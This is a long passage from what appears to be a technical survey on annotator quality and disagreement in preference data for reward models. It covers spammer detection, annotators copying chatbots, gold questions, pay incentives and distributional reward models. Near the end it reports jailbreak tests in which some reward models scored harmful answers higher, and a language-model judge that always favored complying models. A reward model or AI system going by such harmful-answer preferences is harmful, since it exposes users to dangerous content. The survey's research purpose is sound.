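The paper's most important claim is that inconsistent annotators are more lenient about harm. Besides the 13-point gap between the more and less consistent halves of the PluriHarms annotators, it reports a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score. If the less consistent annotators really do judge harm less well, a model trained on a simple average of everyone's scores would be too permissive.

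This analysis didn't use repeated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator *a* and theme *t*:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s scores in random groups of prompts}}$$

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, which is evidence that their scores had at least some structure. But each theme contains milder and more serious prompts, and an annotator who distinguishes between them also gets a higher ratio.

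Suppose every prompt in a theme is at least moderately harmful, and two annotators never change their minds. The strict one gives 100 to anything moderately harmful or worse and 0 to everything else. All of this annotator's scores within the theme are 100, so the ratio is 0. The lenient one gives 100 only to very harmful prompts, which make up half of the theme and a third of the dataset, so the ratio is 0.25/0.222, or about 1.13. Both are consistent, but the lenient one looks unreliable. Someone whose scores are near the top of the scale has less room to vary, and dividing by each person's own variance doesn't correct for this. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore come from the measure itself.

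The researchers reported that 18.6% of majority verdicts changed after filtering. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted the verdict as "harmful" if most of the five scores were above 50. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. Together that is 28 of 150 prompts, which is close to 18.6%. Filtering out the less consistent half would account for 17 of those changes, or about 11% of prompts.

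Even the 11% needs to be compared with the effect of keeping a random half of the annotators, which would probably change some verdicts too because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Filtering could remove careless judgments or people who see more difference between mild and serious requests.

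### Separating fatigue from the lack of a preference

A changed answer isn't necessarily a bad one. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that choices vary, and at a score gap of 2, two independent attempts at the same pair will match only 79% of the time. The 68% match rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is what we would expect if participants picked their usual response 80% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable. The problem is greater when choices depend on something a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses or how late in the day it is.

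The paper's proposed checks could be adapted to find out which is happening. For routine work, the paper suggests repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably in a different session. Repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. But a low match rate on these repeats could come from either fatigue or the lack of a settled preference.

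To separate the two, each annotator could judge the same pairs three times on different days, twice at the start of a session and once at the end of a long one. The two rested answers would show how much people's choices vary anyway. If the late answers matched the rested ones less often than the rested ones matched each other, the difference would be due to fatigue or something else about long sessions. The late session should come first for some annotators and last for others, so that remembering the pairs doesn't distort the comparison. Half of the pairs should have a clear winner, and the responses should sometimes switch sides. The main explanations predict different results:

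| Cause | Rested, clear winner | Rested, contested pair | End of a long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Stable | Mostly stable | Less stable, with more choices based on length or position |
| No settled preference | Stable | Unstable | About the same as when rested |
| Constant carelessness | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |
| A different reading of the guidelines | Stable | Stable, but different from other people's answers | About the same as when rested |

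The test would work better for a group than for individuals. With 20 repeated pairs and a true match rate of 80%, one person's measured rate has a margin of error of about 18 points. With 200 people, the margin for the group falls to between one and two points, which is small enough to detect a modest effect of session length.

The remedy would also depend on the results. If answers got worse only at the end of long sessions, the developer could shorten the sessions or add breaks. If rested annotators kept changing their minds about contested pairs, breaks wouldn't help, and the developer could let them answer "unsure" or record how often they chose each response.

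## Spammers and hidden use of language models

Researchers use the term "spammers" for annotators whose labels don't depend on what the responses contain. Spammers may click at random to finish sooner, misunderstand the task completely or have a script do it, but their motive makes no difference to the data. They differ from tired annotators, who produce less accurate labels, most of which still do depend on the responses.

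Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose label is statistically independent of the true one. For preference pairs, let α be the probability that an annotator picks the left-hand response when it is better (the sensitivity), and β the probability that they pick the right-hand response when that one is better (the specificity). The spammer score is

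$$S = (\alpha + \beta - 1)^2$$

Despite the name, a low score indicates a spammer. The table assumes that each side is better half the time:

| Annotator | α | β | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Right on 80% of pairs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.36 |
| Clicks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the left side | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the worse response | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

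With two possible labels, an annotator who is always wrong may have misread the scale. Once reversed, their labels are as informative as a perfect annotator's, and the Dawid–Skene model can reverse them automatically. With three or more possible labels, a spammer is someone whose mix of answers stays the same whatever the true label is.

Calculating α and β requires the true labels, so Raykar and Yu use a version of the EM algorithm to estimate the labels along with α and β. The algorithm first assumes that each annotator is probably a spammer. It then drops the annotators whose labels give no evidence against this and estimates the true labels again from the remaining annotators' labels.

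### Why the order of responses matters

Suppose a developer always shows a new model's response on the left, and that response is better in 75% of pairs. Someone who always clicks left will be right 75% of the time, although their spammer score is still 0. All their labels will favor the new model, so the reward model will learn to prefer its style. If the developer randomizes the sides, the same clicks favor each model equally often and become random error. If one label in ten then comes from someone who always clicks left, a score gap of 2 shrinks to about 1.7, but the better response still scores higher.

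Randomizing the order of responses doesn't help with annotators who always pick the longer one, even though they also score 0 when length is unrelated to quality.

### Spam in a commercial project

Scale AI, one of the two vendors behind HelpSteer3-Preference, also ran a program called Bulba Experts that produced training data for Google. In 2025 *Inc.* magazine obtained internal documents about spam in the program between March 2023 and April 2024. They describe contributors submitting gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers got paid, and that some came back through a VPN after the company caught them. A former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients required. Landymore summarizes the investigation in the Futurism article *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14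 Billion Into*.

Scale AI disputes this account. It said the documents show it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The reporting doesn't establish how much spam got through, or how much of the work involved preference labels.

The documents also describe crude countermeasures. Some memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would exclude honest workers too. Other guidance advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, which detects AI-written text but can't help with a preference label because the label is a single click.

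### Testing filters on known spammers

Developers could instead try to detect spammers from their labels. To test how well this works, researchers need data in which someone has already identified the spammers by other means. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two suitable. Most of the others either never identified spammers or no longer had the spammers' labels. The 22 included MultiPref and HelpSteer2, neither of which identifies spammers.

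The first dataset was DICES-350, the chatbot safety judgments that Oesterling and colleagues also used. Its 123 annotators gave their judgments on a three-point scale, and its creators had flagged 19 of them as spammers. The second was a survey of 207 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experiences of this work. The survey's creators had flagged 40 of them as spammers. Both datasets' creators relied on several kinds of evidence, such as attention checks and patterns in the labels.

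Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators with three filters and removed progressively more of the lowest-ranked ones. The first filter used MACE's estimate of how often each annotator gives the correct label instead of following a personal habit. The second used each annotator's average Cohen's kappa with the other annotators. The third, CrowdTruth, multiplies an annotator's similarity to other individuals by their similarity to the group's combined label, and gives less weight to disagreements about ambiguous items.

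The researchers then measured the share of people each filter classified correctly. Keeping everyone correctly classifies 104 of the 123 people in DICES-350, or 85%, and 81% of those in the survey. A filter can beat this only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. In DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat it as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and worked best at 2–4%. At that rate, they removed at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers remained. CrowdTruth soon did worse than keeping everyone, and in the survey no filter ever did better.

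Removing more than about 5% of people also moved the average label for each item further from the average among people who weren't spammers. The filters, especially CrowdTruth, reduced the variety of labels for each item. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that the filters often removed people with minority opinions instead of spammers.

Most spammers had scores and answer patterns within the normal range. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer throughout. Raykar and Yu instead describe a spammer as someone flipping a coin, although their score also covers people who repeat one answer. This finding supports the conclusion about dissenters, because removing people who always give the popular answer should make the labels more varied.

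### Why uniform spammers can look reliable

Suppose 70% of annotators call each conversation safe and 30% call it unsafe. A spammer who always answers "safe" will match a randomly chosen colleague 70% of the time. Two annotators who give their own opinions will match only 58% of the time, so the spammer looks more reliable than the honest annotators.

Fleisig and colleagues tested three filters, MACE, kappa and CrowdTruth, on simulated spammers. When the spammers answered at random, all three filters did better than keeping every annotator. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, MACE identified them perfectly in DICES-350, but kappa and CrowdTruth did worse than keeping everyone. In the survey, all three filters failed against this second kind of spammer. Most of the survey's questions had the same most common answer, so MACE treated the spammers' answer as correct.

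Kappa should have ranked these spammers near the bottom, because someone who always gives the same answer has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone whose answers vary. But kappa is undefined for two people who both repeat the same single answer, and how such pairs were handled may have affected the ranking.

Uniform spammers should also be easier to spot in preference data. If the order of responses is random, neither side should win much more often than the other, so someone who picks the left side 50 times in a row is almost certainly not reading. The loss of dissenters is more likely to carry over to preference data, because a person with unusual tastes disagrees with the majority whether they rate one response or compare two. This is a good reason to filter lightly. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence from outside the labels, such as the time an annotator spends on each item or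 their answers to test questions.

### When annotators copy a language model

An annotator who pastes each pair of responses into a chatbot and copies its choice isn't a spammer in Raykar and Yu's sense, because a good chatbot often picks the better response. But the developer doesn't get the human judgment it paid for. Developers who openly use language models as labelers at least know which labels came from a model. When annotators use them secretly, several labels from one model can look like independent human judgments.

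*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a summarization task. The estimate is old and covers a writing task, so it is weak evidence about how many people now copy preference labels from language models.

Agreement checks can make this problem worse, because the Dawid–Skene model may give its highest accuracy estimates to two annotators who copy the same chatbot.

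Zhang and colleagues' solution is to look for information that annotators share with each other but not with the model. The developer first asks a language model to label the same pairs and groups them by its answer, *Z*. Within each group, the method compares how often two annotators match on the same pair with how often they match on two different pairs. For labels with two options, the score is

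$$\sum_k P(Z=k)\,\big[P(\text{match on same pair} \mid Z=k) - P(\text{match on different pairs} \mid Z=k)\big]$$

Suppose the model is right on 70% of the pairs for which it picks A, and two careful annotators are each right 85% of the time. Their answers match on about 75% of these pairs. One annotator's answer on one of these pairs matches the other's answer on a different one 54% of the time, so their score, the difference between the two rates, is 0.21. Two people who copy the model answer A every time, so they match 100% of the time in both comparisons and score 0. Annotators who click at random or always give the same answer also score 0.

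People who copy from the same chatbot may submit different labels, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues had five language models label each item three times, and found that two sets of labels from the same model remained correlated even after they grouped the items by their labels in the third set. But people's labels were more strongly correlated with each other, which is enough to detect someone who copies the model on some or all pairs. It may not be enough to detect someone who reads the responses and combines their own opinion with a chatbot's.

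### The test on preference data

No public preference dataset identifies annotators who copied a model, so Zhang and colleagues simulated them in MultiPref. They replaced up to 20% of the annotators with each of three types of cheater: those who copied GPT-4's labels, those who guessed at random, and those who gave the most common label on 90% of pairs. They measured each detection method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

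| Method | Average AUC | AUC in the worst tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 or less |
| Same-pair minus different-pair matches, without the model's labels | 0.70 | 0.43 or less |
| Agreement on answers that differ from the model's | 0.70 | 0.45 or less |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 or less |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.77 or less |

The other methods sometimes ranked cheaters above the original annotators, while the new method stayed well above chance. On three sets of labels for offensive and toxic comments, it beat the best alternative by only 0.01 to 0.02.

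An AUC of 0.85 means that an original annotator scores below a cheater in 15% of comparisons. That error rate is too high to justify firing people automatically, but the scores could help a company decide whose work to check. Some of these apparent errors may be correct detections, since MultiPref's original annotators could already include people who copied a model.

The developer and the simulated copiers also used the same model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer who doesn't know which chatbot people use should calculate the score with several models and take the lowest. If every copier uses a different model, or there are only a few copiers, Dawid–Skene works well because there is no longer a large group of copiers giving similar answers.

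More fundamentally, the method rewards anything people share that the model lacks. What they share is useful information if people are the better judges, but if the model is better, it may be a common human mistake, such as trusting a confident tone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters more now that annotators can copy from models much stronger than GPT-4.

### Gold questions

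Developers can also test annotators directly by mixing in gold questions, whose answers they already know. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) and a follow-up, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai et al., 2025), study these checks with a simple model in which an annotator reads each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. If a gold question is so clear that any careful reader gets it right, the annotator answers it correctly with probability (1 + η)/2. Someone who reads 80% of pairs carefully will therefore get 90% of gold questions right on average.

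Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a gold question must have a clear answer and look like the other items. If people are split 50–50 on a pair, a wrong answer could mean carelessness or a different taste. If the question is easy to recognize, annotators can save their effort for it. The researchers recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a 25% chance of passing two questions but only a 0.1% chance of passing ten.

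To find suitable pairs, they use a reward model to select those with the most confident predictions, and suggest that experts then check the selection. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth.

They then tested two kinds of gold question on 90 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and earned a bonus of half the base pay for getting both right. For half of the participants, the gold questions looked like ordinary pairs. For the others, they included an instruction to select a particular response. The table shows accuracy on the seven remaining pairs:

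| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying careful annotators. That is plausible, but with 45 people per version and seven pairs each, a four-point advantage could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the same bonus, so the experiment also can't show whether the bonus made people more careful.

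Gold questions are hardest to write for the subjective tasks that depend most on human judgment. If two condolence messages are both kind and well written, nobody can say in advance which is better. A developer can use an obviously rude message as the alternative, but this only tests whether annotators notice rudeness. Letting a reward model choose the questions has a similar drawback. Its most confident predictions will be on easy pairs, which a chatbot will probably also get right, so people who copy a chatbot will pass. If the reward model favors long responses, annotators who always pick the longer one may pass too. Including some pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better would help catch these annotators.

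### Expert checks and repeated pairs

A company could instead have an expert relabel some of each annotator's work, but disagreements about taste make this inefficient. Suppose that on every pair, 70% of annotators and 70% of experts prefer the same response. An annotator who reads every pair will agree with the expert 58% of the time, while one who tosses a coin on a fifth of them will agree 56.4% of the time. A company would need to check roughly 10,000 pairs to tell these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

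Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated a best case, in which the checker knows exactly what share of people would prefer each response. On three of four preference datasets, assessing each annotator reliably still took 100 to 500 pairs. They point out that a company able to pay for so much expert work could hire the experts as annotators instead.

One proposal for detecting spammers is to show annotators some pairs twice and count how often they repeat their answer. Differences in taste don't affect the result, because each annotator is compared only with themselves. If careful people repeat their answer 95% of the time, someone who answers a fifth of pairs at random will repeat theirs 86% of the time, and the company can tell the two apart with a little over 100 repeated pairs.

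This advantage depends on people having stable preferences. If careful annotators give the same answer only 68% of the time when a question is repeated, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the company will need about 1,900 repeats.

The method also assumes that careless people toss coins, whereas the most recognizable spammers in DICES-350 gave uniform answers. Someone who always clicks left will look perfectly consistent unless the responses switch sides the second time. Someone who always picks the longer response will look consistent either way. The table shows what we should expect from each check, though nobody has compared them in a single trial:

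| Annotator | Clear gold questions | Repeats with sides switched | Comparison with a model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Always picks the left side | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Always picks the longer response | Caught only if some correct answers are shorter | Missed | Often missed if others also favor length |
| Copies a chatbot | Usually missed | Usually missed | Caught if the developer uses a similar model |
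| Careful, with unusual tastes | Passes | Passes | May be wrongly flagged |

### Paying for careful work

A company can use these checks to set pay as well as to remove people. Both papers on monitoring treat setting pay as a problem of hidden effort. The company can't see how carefully someone reads, and reading carefully takes work, so a fixed payment gives annotators a reason to skim.

The simplest remedy is to pay annotators a bonus for passing a test, but they will adjust their effort to the pass mark. If 80 correct answers out of 100 earn the bonus, they have little reason to be much more careful than that requires. Some will then fall just short through bad luck, and people who dislike uncertain pay will want higher wages to compensate. The alternative is to pay a little more for each correct or consistent answer, so that no single answer affects their pay very much.

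Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the two schemes mathematically by how much worse off each leaves the company than if it could observe effort perfectly. This loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for a bonus and 1/*n* for pay per correct answer, where *n* is the number of checked items. Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the loss to about 42% of what it was with a bonus, and to 25% with pay per correct answer. These rates describe large samples and leave out constants, so they don't show which scheme is cheaper for a particular project. Liu, Cai and colleagues note that the bonus's pass mark gives the company clearer control over the level of effort.

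Neither paper uses real annotators to compare the two schemes, and real annotators may find ways to earn the money without reading the responses. Annotators paid for consistency can earn the maximum by always picking the longer response, while those paid for agreeing with colleagues have a reason to guess the popular answer instead of giving their own.

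## When annotators disagree for good reasons

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two annotators who read both carefully and understand their guidelines can still choose differently without either making a mistake, because one wants advice and the other wants a quick answer.

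This pair comes from MultiPref. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues used MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to study how often annotators clearly prefer different responses, and why.

### How often preferences diverge

In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses. They picked one or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, people rated each response separately for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues started with three people per sample and added two more if the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. Zhang and colleagues converted these ratings into preferences, treating a one-point difference between the two responses as slight and a larger one as significant. They used the full set of annotations because the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the most contested samples.

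A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them significantly preferred their choice. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had an annotator who significantly preferred it.

Annotator error alone could clearly produce a lot of splits, so these rates don't show that anyone had a good reason to disagree. Suppose one response is always better and each annotator independently picks it 84% of the time, the accuracy that InstructGPT's agreement rate implies. Four annotators would then split on half of all pairs, and three would split on 40%. The real rates exclude slight disagreements, so they aren't directly comparable with these figures. More labels per pair also mean more splits, which may be one reason the rate is higher in MultiPref than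 in HelpSteer2, where most samples have three labels.

### What people disagreed about

To look for reasons, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each. The table gives the share of pairs with each cause, in percent:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes it and the other acts it out | 20 | 22 |
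| Length | The necklace question | 38 | 44 |
| Format | Numbered points or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Taste | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14 | 22 |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | Whether to describe physical discipline for pets | 16 | 0 |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4 | 4 |
| Answering or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5 | 4 |
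| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to challenge a prejudiced question | 20 | 0 |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14 | 24 |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. The four causes listed between complexity and errors are especially likely to overlap, since two describe the reason for a refusal and two describe the choice the annotator faced. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why it has more disputes about safety.

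Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not from annotators' errors. But the sample is small. The error figures represent 7 and 12 pairs, so the true rates could be from 7% to 26% in MultiPref and 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2. The researchers also judged the causes from the responses, without asking the annotators. When two responses differed in length, the annotators may have wanted different lengths, or a tired annotator may have picked the longer one without reading it. The table is good evidence that most of these pairs contained differences careful people could disagree about, but weaker evidence that those differences caused the annotators' disagreements.

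Averages can hide such disagreements. In the published HelpSteer2 data, the correlation between a response's length rating and its helpfulness rating is only 0.06. That could mean few annotators care about length, but the correlation could also be this low if half of the annotators wanted longer answers and half wanted shorter ones.

### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one combined label per pair, and others on every annotator's label as a separate example. They compared the models' scores on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Ideally, when people are divided between two responses, a reward model would give them similar scores.

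One reward model, trained to predict combined ratings in HelpSteer2, treated the most divisive pairs of responses more like clear wins than like ties. On average, it scored its favored response 1.57 points higher than the other when annotators had agreed on a winner, and 0.86 points higher when most had called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 points on diverging pairs and 1.34 on pairs where annotators had significant preferences in both directions.

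Training on every label made the models less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the Bradley–Terry model's average probability for its favored response fell from 79% to 67%. But the model was still about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. In principle, a 60–40 split should teach the model a smaller gap between two responses' scores than a unanimous vote would. But the model can give each response only one score, and it has to score responses it has never seen. A response that half of people love and half dislike can get the same middling score as one that everybody finds adequate.

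### Adding a spread to the score

A distributional reward model predicts a range of opinions about each response. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the reward for response *A* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model predicts both. The difference between two rewards is then also a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

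The term ρ is used only in training. It accounts for people judging similar responses alike, and it increases with the share of annotators who called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 in either direction counts as a slight preference, and anything larger counts as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of each label to the observed share.

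Suppose two responses have equal means and ρ is 0. If each σ is 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If each σ is 2, it predicts that 14% will call a tie and 60% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. An ordinary reward model would give the two responses equal scores in both cases.

The researchers tested how well each model found pairs with significant preferences in both directions. They measured this with AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

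| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier distributional model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicts all five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

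The best new model's AUC was about 0.16 higher than the best Bradley–Terry model's on each dataset, and on MultiPref it didn't lose accuracy. The gain is probably real, but each AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 if contested pairs were as common in the test as in the full data. An AUC of 0.65 is too low for a developer to rely on the model to sort pairs automatically, but the model could still help researchers choose which pairs to send to more annotators.

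### How standard training combines conflicting preferences

A developer who ignores disagreement still ends up with a rule for settling it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define "hidden context" as anything that affects a label but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which quality they were judging. They prove that standard preference learning settles disagreement by ranking responses by their average win rate against the other responses, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

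An equation from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, shows why. For *m* responses, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a \succ b) \;=\; \lambda\, r(a) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

for every response *a*. The left side is the average share of people who prefer *a* to each other response, and λ is a small penalty on extreme scores. The right side increases with *r*(*a*), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

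Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The scores in the last column leave out the small penalty and set A to zero:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

Most people prefer A to B, yet B gets the higher score because everyone prefers B to C. The scores imply that 63% of people would choose B over A, but only 45% would. If the developer had left C out of the data, A would have scored 0.2 points above B.

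*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colors and calls the result counterintuitive. But B is a reasonable compromise, since it is nobody's last choice and 45% of people rank A last. Letting the winner depend on which other responses happen to be in the data seems harder to defend. Procaccia and colleagues show that near-duplicates also change the scores. If the data contained nine almost identical versions of A, they would overtake B. The researchers' remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble others.

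Borda count can also reward dishonest answers. If A's supporters always claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win. Annotators who see isolated pairs would find this hard to organize, but a coordinated group of users might manage it.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and minus 1 point to everyone else. Its average benefit is 1.2 points, but 80% of labels favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They add that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because the people with the most extreme preferences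 would gain influence.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the theorem describes an ideal case. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Neither condition holds in practice, and the policy's behavior also depends on what the starting model tends to write. The exact ranking may therefore differ from the one the theorem predicts, but the scores will still depend on what the developer chose to compare.

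### What majority voting and deletion change

In the example above, the developer used every label. If a large group had voted on each pair and the developer had kept only the majority's choice, A would have beaten both B and C and received the highest score. A decision that looks like data cleaning can change which response scores highest. Majority votes can also form a cycle with no overall winner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if people's preferences can take any form, cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. Cycles should be rarer among people who share most of their opinions.

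Majority voting also exaggerates weak preferences. If 60% of people prefer a response, a reward model trained on single labels learns a score gap of 0.41. Majority votes of three favor the same response 65% of the time, which raises the gap to 0.61, and majority votes of five raise it to 0.77. The larger gap is closer to the truth if the other 40% are making mistakes, but if they have different tastes, it makes the policy more one-sided than the people it learned from.

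Deleting contested pairs avoids taking a side in training, but the reward model still has to score similar responses later, using what it learned from the remaining pairs. For example, if annotators agree that technical questions need long answers but disagree about everyday ones, deleting the disputed pairs could teach the model to favor long answers to all questions.

HelpSteer2 is the best-known case for strict filtering. After removing about half of all annotations, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 3 70B that scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test in which the model must score the better of two responses higher. Llama 3 70B trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, scored 66.1%. But the newer dataset also had better responses and different prompts, and no comparison isolated the effect of filtering. RewardBench designates a winner for each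 item, so it can't measure what filtering loses when there is no right answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some of the disagreement came from individual preferences rather than from misunderstanding the task.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared how much five ways of handling disagreement in training reduced the toxicity of a model's output. Keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242, and averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229. Majority voting reduced it by 0.158, little more than picking one rating at random (0.146). Keeping only unanimous items reduced it by 0.039, perhaps partly because the training set was smaller. Lower toxicity doesn't prove that a model represents people's views better.

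### One standard or several

Some developers want a single consistent standard, and their case is strongest on safety. Suppose 20% of annotators think a chatbot should answer a dangerous request, and the chatbot matches that split by answering 20% of the time. Someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting an answer at least once. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, generally favor representing several views, but accept that people may share a standard on safety. They also say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often the safer choice on highly sensitive issues.

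Conflicting labels can also cause technical problems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. *RE-PO* (2025) treats dissent in MultiPref as a sign of unreliability, as Huang and colleagues later did, and estimates a reliability score for each annotator. It reports better results than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and the gains persisted with a different language model as judge.

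These results don't settle whether the dissenters were wrong, because the judges have a similar weakness to the reward models. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged and 73% of those where they agreed. They then used their distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model judge. In 21 of them, some models had refused and others had complied, and the judge always favored the models that complied. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge ruled against that model five times. A developer who deliberately trains a model to refuse or ask questions in such cases will get lower scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive prompts out of general benchmarks.

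People who want models to represent several views also have to show that the views are real. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that researchers should establish whether a label expresses a preference before they decide how to combine it with others. If an annotator had no opinion, keeping the label only adds noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a hate speech dataset to suggest that combining labels makes models overconfident on contested questions, but it acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean one person misread the post. Collecting several labels from each person would help, because real preferences should show up repeatedly.

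The two sides are partly talking about different prompts. A developer can reasonably insist on one answer about mixing painkillers with alcohol and still let people choose how long it should be. Keeping the disagreement can even make a model stricter. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's dataset, separately and together. They tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer:

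| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the first percentile of the predicted range, so a response gets a low score if either standard would rate it very low. Using this score nearly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the ordinary model, but lowered accuracy by two points. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on these scores would behave.

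### Methods that keep the disagreement

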